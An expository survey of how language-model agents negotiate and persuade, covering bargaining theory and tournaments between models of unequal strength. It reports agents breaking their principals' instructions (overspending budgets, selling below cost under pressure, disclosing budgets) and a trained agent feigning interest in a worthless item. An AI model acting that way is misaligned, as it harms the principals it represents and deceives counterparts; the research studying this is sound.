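# Capability gaps between language model agents in negotiation and persuasion

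## How language model agents bargain and persuade, and how their capability gap is measured

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write new text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a goal, a list of permitted actions and the freedom to act over several steps. Such agents now haggle over prices, buy goods and argue a case for a person or firm, whom economists call the principal. When the principals on both sides of a deal use agents, the two models are often unequal. One side may pay for a company's best model while the other uses a small free one.

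The capability gap between two agents is the difference in their general ability. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of automated haggling in consumer markets, reports that people whose agent is the weaker one face significant financial loss. But a more capable agent may also find deals that a weaker one would miss, which would benefit both principals. Weighing these possibilities requires a few terms from the economics of bargaining and some caution about how researchers measure ability.

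### One negotiation, turn by turn

Each agent starts with instructions that the other side never sees. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) includes the instructions for two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one acting as seller and the other as buyer. The seller was told its role and instructed to get the highest possible price, but never to sell below a set minimum. The buyer was likewise instructed to get the lowest possible price and never to pay more than a set maximum. Before every move, the agent had to write out its strategy in parentheses, and the software removed that text before forwarding the message to the other side.

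In one sample run, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100, so only a price in that range could suit both. The seller opened at $2,000, with a private note about setting the tone for a high final price. The buyer rejected this, the seller came down to $1,500, and the buyer countered with $1,000. The seller refused that offer, which would have left it no gain. The buyer then went up to $1,050. The seller noted privately that this was acceptable but still asked for $1,200, reasoning that a higher price was possible. The buyer refused again, and the two reached a deal after further concessions.

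Free conversation of this sort is hard to score at scale because a message such as "similar items go for $60" could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) solved this by giving agents separate commands for making a binding offer, answering one, sending a message and walking out. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer replies, and they alternate turns for at most ten rounds. Accepting an offer fixes the price and ends the negotiation. If either agent walks out, or the tenth round ends without an acceptance, there is no deal.

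Agents persuade each other through the messages they send. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) listed threats, rewards and appeals among the common types of argument, and wrote that these serve to change which deals the other side will accept or how it ranks them. Some experiments study argument without any bargaining over price. In these, one agent, the persuader, tries to change a belief or choice of another agent, the target, and researchers measure how much that belief or choice changes.

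### Scoring the outcome

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Suppose the seller's reservation price is $50 and the buyer's is $90. A deal at any price between the two creates a total gain, or surplus, of $40 and leaves neither side worse off than no deal. At $75, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15, so the seller's share of the surplus is 25/40, or 62.5%, and the buyer's is 37.5%.

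Surplus share counts only the negotiations that succeed, so researchers report it alongside the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. If deals are of similar size, an agent that obtains 80% of the surplus but closes half its deals earns less than one that obtains 60% and closes all of them. An agent can also have a high deal rate but accept poor terms. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the agents that closed at least 97% of feasible deals scored between 0.52 and 0.69 for surplus obtained, and the lowest scorer among them had the highest deal rate, 99.9%.

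A limit violation is a deal that leaves an agent's own principal worse off than no deal, which economists call a breach of individual rationality. In the example, a seller that accepts $45 commits a violation, as does a buyer that pays $95. Violations are easiest to see when no price works for both sides. If the seller needs $90 and the buyer can pay only $50, every price harms at least one principal, so the agents should walk away. Bergemann and colleagues built a third of their tournament scenarios this way, and a high deal rate in those scenarios is a sign of failure. Deng and colleagues saw a milder form of this weakness while writing their agents' instructions. The agents sometimes treated the minimum price as a target until the researchers repeated several times that it was absolute.

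Anchoring means opening with an extreme offer that pulls the final price towards it. An agent's concession rate is the fraction of its remaining room that it gives up per round. For example, a seller that will accept no less than $50 has $50 of room when it asks for $100, so dropping to $90 is a concession of 20%.

### Dividing a surplus and enlarging it

When price is the only issue, each dollar that one side gains comes from the other. With more issues, both sides can gain if they value the issues differently. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a shared pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, each slice Alice takes leaves one fewer for Bob. But if Alice is much hungrier than Bob, and Bob cares a lot about having a thick crust, Bob can give up slices in return for a thick crust and both end up better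 off.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a negotiation in which a trained agent and a person had to divide a book, a hat and three balls. To the agent, the book was worth 6 points, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. To the person, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The agent took the book and the hat for 10 points and the person took the balls for 6, a joint total of 16. The opposite division would have given the person 4 points and the agent none.

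An agent that negotiates better than its counterpart might take a larger share of a fixed total, or it might find the trade that raises the total from 4 to 16. Experiments in which agents bargain only over price can hardly detect the second effect, because the agents can create more value only by closing more of the feasible deals, or by closing them sooner where delay reduces their value.

### Early work

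Automated negotiation is older than language models. For most of its history, agents exchanged structured offers without natural language, and researchers compared their strategies in events such as the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which gave each agent a predefined table of values. Jennings and colleagues had already written in 2001 that where the rules leave room for strategy, the agent with the better reasoning model earns the greater reward. Lewis and colleagues introduced free language in 2017. They collected 5,808 negotiations between people over books, hats and balls, and first trained an agent to imitate them, which made it fluent but too ready to compromise. They then improved it by having it practice against a fixed copy of the imitator and simulate how the conversation would continue after each candidate reply. The improved agent averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against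 the imitator's 4.2. It also learned, without being designed to, to feign interest in a worthless item and later concede it. Its lead was smaller against people, with an average of 4.6 points to their 4.2. Only 57% of those negotiations ended in agreement, because many people preferred getting nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

General-purpose models made special training unnecessary, and by 2024 researchers could set commercial models against each other. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three games: a resource swap, a split of $100 and a sale. The study paired GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 in both orders, with 60 negotiations per ordered pair. GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall. As a buyer with a maximum of 60, facing sellers with a cost of 40, it paid 41 on average and so captured 95%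 of the surplus. The models were error-prone by later standards. In about a fifth of its sales games, GPT-3.5 misread its production cost as the price it was supposed to sell at. Its confusion could also hurt the stronger model. In one split of $100, GPT-4 offered half, GPT-3.5 responded by proposing to exchange money it did not have, and GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice while raising its own offer to $70. These models are now several generations old and the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still pair different models in both roles.

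### Four measures of the gap

NegotiationArena could rank four named models. Asking how outcomes change as the gap widens requires a scale, and studies have used four.

The most common is the Elo rating, which the chess master Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score of a contest, that is, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw:

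Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models by showing users two anonymous answers to the same question and counting votes for the better one. Later that year, LMSYS (2023) switched the site to the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which gives more stable ratings. The site later became LMArena, and its scores are still widely known as Elo.

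These ratings are a weak guide to bargaining ability because they record what people like to read in a chat window. Companies can also inflate them by privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), doing this with ten variants raised the published rating by about 100 points, enough to make a model appear to be a 64% favourite against an equally capable one.

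Computing Elo from the negotiations themselves removes the first problem, but it counts a win by one dollar as much as a win by forty. An agent that wins more often can also earn less. In the resource-swap game that Bianchi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 76% of decisive games when GPT-4 moved second, and Claude beat GPT-4 in 72% when Claude moved second, but Claude's average payoff in those games was higher, at 2.45 against 1.38. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranked agents with a statistical model built for continuous payoffs.

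Parameter count, the number of a model's adjustable values, is easier to define. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) sorted models into three groups of under 3 billion, 4 to 14 billion and 15 to 70 billion parameters. The measure is of little use for leading commercial models because their makers rarely disclose it. It is also only a rough indicator of skill, since larger models did not reliably play better across five strategic games in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026).

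Product tiers are the most realistic of the four measures, because they are all that many buyers of AI services see, but they are probably also the crudest. They rank a provider's models without showing how far apart the models are, and one company's middle tier may match another's best. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), tier predicted limit violations well. These occurred in 19.2% of negotiations with baseline models and in at most 0.6% with mid-tier and flagship ones. The provider's identity was a more reliable predictor of which side gained than capability rank was.

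Finally, researchers can hold the model constant and vary test-time compute, the computation it spends reasoning before it answers, usually counted in tokens (word fragments). *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a benchmark for comparison, in which independent repeated attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose one side makes ten attempts and keeps the best, while the other makes a single attempt of the same quality. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins ten times in eleven, or 91%, which is the win rate a 400-point Elo lead implies. Negotiation rarely allows this, since an agent cannot take back an offer and try again. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied both LMArena Elo and reasoning budget, and found that a larger budget did not reliably improve bargaining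 results.

### Self-play and cross-play

Whatever the scale, a capability gap affects results only when different agents meet. In self-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself, so the gap is zero, and each copy gets half of what the pair obtains when results are averaged over both roles. Self-play can still show how often a model reaches agreement and whether one role has an advantage. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly with itself, with 51.5% going to the seller, while OpenAI's o3 as seller took 67.7% from o3 as buyer. The uneven split in o3's self-play does not show that the seller was more capable, since both sides were the same model.

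In cross-play, different models negotiate with each other. As seller against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker buyer, o3 took 88.4%, 20.7 percentage points more than before. The seller and its role were the same, so the increase came from the change of opponent.

Davidson and colleagues point out that self-play can also overstate or understate a model's ability. A cooperative model may do well against its own copy but lose to a model that exploits its cooperation, and a model that deadlocks with itself may beat weaker opponents. In their self-play games, GPT-4 reached agreement only 28% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 followed instructions better. Davidson and colleagues had every agent play both sides and both starting positions, then averaged the results so that role and order would not distort the comparisons.

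Averaging does not remove every confounding factor. Replacing one model with another changes training and default bargaining style as well as ability, and the provider effect in the supply-chain study suggests that style matters a good deal. Comparing sizes within one model family, or reasoning budgets within one model, reduces this problem but covers a narrower range of the gaps that principals will meet in practice.

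## What theory predicts when one party is more skilled

The standard economic results on how two parties divide a surplus assume that neither party makes mistakes. This assumption makes the results a useful baseline. If a more capable agent gains more than the baseline allows, the extra must come from something the theory assumes away.

### The division between equals

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from an opportunity to trade. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He then set conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other deal may be better for both people. Two people in symmetrical positions must gain equally, which is how he expressed equal skill. Removing options they would not have chosen must leave the deal unchanged, and so must changing the scale used to measure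 either person's satisfaction. The only outcome that meets these conditions maximises the product of the two people's gains in satisfaction, each measured from what that person would have without a deal.

In the earlier sale, with reservation prices of $50 and $90, the product of the gains at a price of $75 is 25 × 15, or 375. At $70 both parties gain $20, and the product reaches its maximum of 400. Nash's solution splits the gains equally whenever the parties can pay each other money, but it can split them unequally when they barter. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a higher product of gains.

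Rasmusen's intuition for the even split is that whoever has the larger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. Economists can represent unequal skill by weighting the two gains in Nash's product. For example, raising the seller's gain to the power 0.7 and the buyer's to the power 0.3 gives the seller 70% of the surplus. But such weights only record who did better, without explaining why. Schelling (1956) had already objected in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "bargaining power" is an empty term if it means only that the winners win.

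### Patience and the order of offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein replaced Nash's conditions with an explicit procedure, which Ray (2006) sets out in *Binding Agreements I*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1. If the other player accepts, the game ends. If not, the turn passes and both lose something by waiting. A player's discount factor is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after one round of delay, so a player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar next round at 90 cents now.

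Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. If player 2 rejects an offer, it can propose in the next round and keep y, which is worth d2·y today. Player 1 therefore offers exactly d2·y and keeps the rest. The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes:

x = 1 − d2·y

y = 1 − d1·x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the proposer's share:

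x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

| Proposer's discount factor | Responder's discount factor | Proposer's share | Proposer's gain from a $40 surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 / 0.19 = 52.6% | $21.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.64 = 93.8% | $37.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 / 0.64 = 15.6% | $6.25 |

Between equally patient players, the proposer has a small advantage that shrinks as patience grows. When both discount factors are 0.99, the proposer gets 50.3%. A difference in patience affects the split far more. In all three cases the responder accepts the first offer.

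A responder cannot do better by threatening to refuse anything below 60%. The threat is not credible because a player who expects 60% tomorrow should accept slightly more than the discounted value of 60% today. Ray proves that no other credible outcome exists by showing that the highest and lowest shares a proposer could get in any credible equilibrium both equal the share given by the formula.

For a person, the discount factor describes how much they actually lose by waiting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that delegation separates this loss from the patience that a prompt assigns to the agent, since a round between models takes seconds while the principal's delays come from reviews and approvals. A principal can therefore instruct its agent to bargain more patiently than the principal would. By Rubinstein's formula, a responder facing a proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 could,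 without any skill, raise its own share from 6.2% to 47.4% by changing its discount factor from 0.4 to 0.9, provided the proposer believed the new value.

### Mistakes and commitments

When both players are fully rational and know everything relevant, both can calculate the same solution, so a capability gap does not change the outcome. Apart from differences in patience, a gap can matter only if a player miscalculates, makes a binding commitment or knows something the other does not.

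Mistakes usually hurt the player who makes them. With both discount factors at 0.9, the responder should get $18.95 of a $40 surplus, so a responder who underrates its position and accepts $12 loses almost $7. But a mistake can also help the player who makes it. Suppose the responder wrongly believes that a rational player never takes less than half, and will hold out forever for that share. A proposer who knows this can do no better than offer half, or $20, at once.

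Schelling argued that bargaining power often comes from visibly limiting one's own choices. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Being more intelligent or better at debate would not help the seller. Schelling thought such qualities could even be a handicap, because a sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

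A principal can achieve the same effect by sending an agent with fixed instructions, as long as the other side can see them and knows that nobody can change them in time. The tactic is risky because both sides may commit to incompatible prices and reach no deal, or the seller of the house might pay the third party to cancel the bet. Language model agents already work from written instructions, but in experiments like the one that Deng and colleagues ran, the opponent cannot read them and has to decide whether to believe any limit the agent announces.

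### What the other side does not know

In most sales, neither party knows the other's reservation price. Suppose the ranges of possible buyer and seller values overlap, so that neither party can be sure a worthwhile deal exists. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can then produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it or someone takes part expecting to lose. No amount of skill can remove this inefficiency. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still starts from this result.

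Some worthwhile deals fail because each party can gain by exaggerating. A seller who overstates its cost gets a better price whenever the deal still goes through, and loses only deals that offered it little. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, restated here in dollars, each party's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Even the best possible procedure then yields a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one such procedure, both parties name a price at the same time, and they split the difference if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $30 asks for $45 and a buyer with a value of $50 bids about $42, so they miss a deal worth $20. Overall, the parties complete 56% of the worthwhile deals and obtain 84% of the available surplus.

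A deal rate below 100% therefore doesn't prove incompetence. If two agents closed every worthwhile deal under these conditions, at least one of them could earn more on average by bargaining differently. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the theorem assumes the gain from a deal is simply the item's value plus or minus the money paid, and that sufficiently risk-averse parties can trade efficiently. An agent instructed that its payoff is price minus cost has the preferences the theorem assumes, at least if it follows its instructions.

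A skilled bargainer can also gain by discovering the other side's private information. Bergemann and colleagues describe bargaining as a form of price discrimination, in which a seller uses a series of offers to find out what each buyer would pay instead of posting one price for everyone. Suppose an item costs a seller $50, and three buyers would pay up to $60, $75 and $90. The best single price is $75, which brings in two buyers and a profit of $50, and leaves the $90 buyer with a gain of $15. Now suppose the seller opens at $90 with each buyer and lowers the price gradually. If each buyer accepts the first price within their limit, the seller earns $75 and the buyers gain nothing. The seller's skill has raised the total surplus from $65 to $75, because the $60 buyer now buys, but the seller gets all of it. A shrewder $90 buyer would hold out until the price fell to $60 and gain $30.

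### Persuading a rational target

A separate baseline for persuasion comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether a persuader can gain anything from a target who is rational and fully aware of the persuader's motives. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, so without evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly.

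Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with a less precise one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. The prosecutor thus wins 60 convictions. The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

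On average, a rational target does no worse with a message than with none, because it can ignore any message that would lead it to worse decisions. It can still do worse than under full disclosure, which would have let the judge decide all 100 cases correctly. With the message, she convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

The assumptions behind this result may not hold for language models. The prosecutor cannot falsify or conceal a finding, but a persuading agent can do both. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, while a target agent seldom sees how its persuader selected the arguments. The judge also revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, which a target agent may not do. If she took every report at face value, a prosecutor who was free to lie would report guilt in all 100 cases, and she would be right in only 30.

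*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an intermediate case, in which some reports are honest, an interested party dictates the rest, and the reader cannot tell them apart. In the prosecutor example, if the prosecutor dictates more than three reports in seven, a finding of guilt is more likely to be false than true, so the judge should always acquit. A target's irrationality does not always help the persuader either. Robertson found that when a judge weighs losses more heavily than gains, a prosecutor who underestimates this tendency cannot persuade her at all.

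Some evidence supports treating models as roughly rational targets. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, cite research in which models approximate correct probabilistic reasoning. They also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Judging by the reviewers' ratings, the smaller model's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is weak evidence that a small model has the same protection as the judge, because a change in belief can look reasonable to a reader and still be larger than the evidence justifies.

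### What a weaker agent can secure

In bargaining over price, a weaker agent can protect its principal without judging the other side's arguments. If it refuses every price worse than its principal's reservation price, the principal ends up no worse off than with no deal. The agent only has to compare each offer with that price, however skilled the opponent is. But the principal must know its reservation price, and the agent must keep to it. The limit violations in the previous section show that some models don't.

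If another buyer makes a firm offer of $80 to the seller whose reservation price is $50, the seller is sure of a $30 gain. The effect of a lower offer, say $60, depends on the theory. Treating $60 as the seller's no-deal outcome in Nash's solution gives a price of $75, halfway between $60 and the buyer's $90 limit. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argued instead that an outside offer is irrelevant unless the bargainer would leave to take it. Equal bargainers would have agreed on $70 anyway, so an offer of $60 changes nothing, while an offer of $80 raises the price to $80. The experiment supported this prediction. Even the $60 offer may help a less skilled seller, because a skilled buyer who could otherwise have pushed the price down to $52 now has to pay at least $60.

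People do not always use this protection. In experiments by Veszteg (2022), Binmore and colleagues' rule came closest to the agreements on average, but the most common agreement was an equal split. When the parties' positions were very unequal, a significant fraction of these splits gave one party less than they could have had by refusing.

Competition can also be worth more than negotiating skill. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions versus Negotiations*, showed that under fairly general conditions a seller earns more from a simple auction with one additional genuine bidder than from the best possible negotiation without that bidder. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and each buyer's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Against a single buyer, even an ideal negotiator can do no better than insist on $50, which the buyer accepts half the time, for an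 average of $25. If two buyers bid against each other, the price rises to the lower of their values, which averages about $33.

How a buyer uses competition between sellers still matters when there are few of them. In the experiments with people in *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations*, buyers collected offers from competing sellers and used them to bargain for lower prices. Compared with an auction where each seller submits a single bid, buyers paid about the same when there were four sellers but more when there were two. A weak buying agent with only two sellers may therefore do better to ask for final bids than to haggle.

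## Bargaining tournaments between models of unequal strength

Tournaments between language models test how much a skill gap matters among agents that make mistakes, unlike the bargainers in theory. Researchers pair each model with the others as both buyer and seller, keep the goods the same, and compare the prices.

### Cars, electronics and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* tested nine models, from GPT-3.5, already old at the time, to the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties, and GPT-4o estimated what each had cost the seller. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the cost and only the buyer saw its budget. The buyer opened, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted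 it.

All 81 pairings of buyer and seller bargained over 50 of the products at five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. For a product with a retail price of $1,000 and a cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $700, the only acceptable price is the seller's cost, so there is nothing to gain. At $560, any price is above the buyer's budget, below the seller's cost, or both.

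The main measure was the price reduction rate, the percentage by which the final price falls below retail. If the $1,000 product sells for $900, the rate is 10%. A higher rate is better for the buyer. Unlike surplus share, the rate does not account for the seller's cost. A 10% discount leaves this seller a $200 profit, but would leave no profit if the product had cost $900.

o3 had the best overall record on this measure and GPT-3.5 the worst. Holding out for a good price did not always bring the most money, however. As a seller, o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the highest total profits, at 13.3 and 12 times those of GPT-3.5, because they combined good margins with a reasonable number of sales. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models sold often but cheaply.

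The researchers estimated what a weak agent costs its principal by replacing one side at a time in a baseline where DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself. They compared the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
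| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

Principals with weak buying agents paid 1% to 2% more, and those with weak selling agents received 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on a seller's profit is larger. If an item costs $800 and would otherwise sell for $1,000, a price 14.13% lower cuts the profit from $200 to about $59. The average payment in the baseline was $1.42 million, so the dollar comparison mostly reflects the property sales. The comparison also leaves out any sales that the weak agents failed to close.

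The seller's model affected prices far more than the buyer's. Discounts from a GPT-3.5 seller differed by at most 2.6 percentage points between buyers, while discounts to a GPT-3.5 buyer differed by up to 14.9 points between sellers. The table shows the same pattern for DeepSeek-R1, where changing the buyer moved the discount by about 3 points and changing the seller moved it by about 11, so GPT-3.5's weakness as an opponent does not explain the difference. The visible retail price may be the reason. A seller can resist any buyer by repeating that price, and a seller that concedes easily does so even to a poor negotiator.

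The researchers also had six models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, negotiate with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. The larger models tended to get better prices as both buyers and sellers.

Some buyer agents spent more than their principals had allowed. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.76% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%, compared with 1.69% for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was only weakly related to bargaining strength, since GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate at 0.36% and o3's was 2.73%. As sellers, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 accepted less than cost in 7.91% and 5.75% of cases, while no other model did so in more than 2.14%. Buyers overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so overspending would mainly hurt people with little money.

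Buyers bargained less when they had more to spend, and average discounts varied by almost 9 points across the five budgets. Some buyers with a budget above the retail price paid more than retail. In the conversations that the researchers read, this often began when the seller asked for the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the seller raised its offer towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

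Weak buyers also had trouble ending negotiations without a deal. With a low budget, Qwen2.5-7B in particular often kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

In that study, both agents could see the retail price, which gave them a common reference point, and one model estimated the costs. Bergemann and colleagues instead drew both sides' reservation prices at random from ranges around each item's past prices, and the agents could look up those past prices. They paired DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller, including each model with itself. Each pair negotiated over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, making 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the listings.

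The table gives each model's average surplus share across its five opponents. The last two columns show this share multiplied by the deal rate to account for failed negotiations.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Share × deal rate, buyer | Share × deal rate, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
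| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus on average. The best and worst sellers were 27 percentage points apart, and the best and worst buyers were 23 points apart, so the choice of buying agent mattered almost as much as the choice of selling agent. The much larger effect of the seller's model in *The Automated but Risky Game* may therefore result from its rules.

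o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in both roles, but the other three models changed places. Gemini 2.5 Flash was by far the worst buyer and a perfectly average seller. Nor did results follow the price of the models. DeepSeek-V3 was the cheapest and did slightly better as a buyer than GPT-4.1, whose output cost about seven times as much.

o3 had the most lopsided results. It took 61.8% of the surplus when buying from DeepSeek-V3, and left the buyer only 11.6% when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suppose an item costs the seller $100 and the buyer will pay up to $160, so the surplus is $60. At the average shares, o3 would sell the item to Flash for about $153 and to a copy of itself for about $141. A principal using Flash would gain about $7 from the purchase, and one using o3 would gain about $19.

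The gap between these two buyers was widest for cheap goods. Flash's share rose from 17% in the fifth of sales with the lowest buyer limits to 30% in the fifth with the highest, while o3's stayed between 44% and 50%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of acceptable prices on expensive items, which makes poor tactics less damaging.

Although o3 bargained hard, it had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. Flash had the lowest rate as buyer, at 86.4%. By closing more deals, o3, the strongest agent in this tournament, helped to realise slightly more of the available surplus, and it also took most of that surplus.

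Differences in instructions may explain why o3 closed so many deals here but relatively few in the earlier consumer-goods study. Bergemann and colleagues gave every agent the same detailed advice on how to open, how to pace its concessions and when to leave. The consumer-goods researchers deliberately did little to tune their prompts.

### Anchoring, concession and patience

o3 differed most from the other four sellers in its opening price, which averaged 3.04 times its cost, compared with 1.97 to 2.14 times for the others. It then cut the gap between its price and its cost by an average of 55% per round, the fastest rate of any seller. With a cost of $100, a seller following these averages would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. A buyer with a limit of $160 would have to refuse the first two prices but could accept the third.

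As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, giving up 47% of the gap between its last offer and its limit each round, compared with 67% for Flash. Suppose two buyers with a limit of $160 both open at $100 and follow these rates. After two concessions, the buyer with Flash's rate is offering about $153 and the one with o3's rate about $143. Quick concessions like Flash's show the seller what the buyer is willing to pay after little bargaining.

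Flash's negotiations as a buyer were also short, lasting 5.72 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lasted 7.07 rounds, and it obtained a much larger share. Patience may also help outside simulations. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

These are correlations across five models, and the measure of concession depends on the opening price. A seller with a cost of $100 that settles at $141 has given up 80% of its room if it opened at $304, but 58% if it opened at $197. Some of o3's apparent readiness to concede therefore follows from its high opening. A seller could also take a large share without extreme anchoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at an ordinary price as a seller, conceded slowly and took 72.6% of the surplus, though its deal rate of 91.7% was the lowest of the five sellers. An experiment that changed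 one tactic at a time within a single model would give better evidence of cause.

The simulated market also favours bold opening offers. A buyer that left without a deal got nothing and could not try another seller, whereas a real customer who hears a price of three times cost may shop elsewhere. The size of the surplus is also artificial, so an 11.6% share of it cannot be converted into a loss on real purchases. Sellers' limits were between 60% and 90% of the lowest past price, and for Craigslist goods the researchers set that lowest price at half the advertised price.

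### Sales at a loss

The weaker agents' smaller shares still left their principals better off than no deal, except in some of the 200 listings where no price could suit both sides. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of those listings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 faced itself, it never sold at a loss.

GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.30% of these cases and Flash in 1.90%, averaged over all five buyers. Each figure is exactly a fifth of that model's rate against o3, so neither model sold at a loss to any other buyer. Testing either model only against itself would not have revealed these losses.

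This is a serious weakness in the protection a reservation price offers a less capable agent. GPT-4.1 and Flash had explicit instructions to refuse losing deals and a set procedure for checking each offer. They followed these instructions against three opponents and their own copies, but pressure from the strongest buyer made them break the instructions in about one case in ten. Buyers kept to their limits much more reliably, and none of the five exceeded its limit in more than 0.4% of the impossible cases.

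### The seller's advantage in later models

The two tournaments discussed so far used models from 2025 or earlier, so their rankings are of little use for choosing an agent today. Later studies can show whether the broader patterns persist. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 alongside two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its 111 tasks covered ten kinds of business, from used phones to company acquisitions, and some involved several buyers or sellers. The cross-play comparison used the simplest type of task, with one buyer, one seller and one product.

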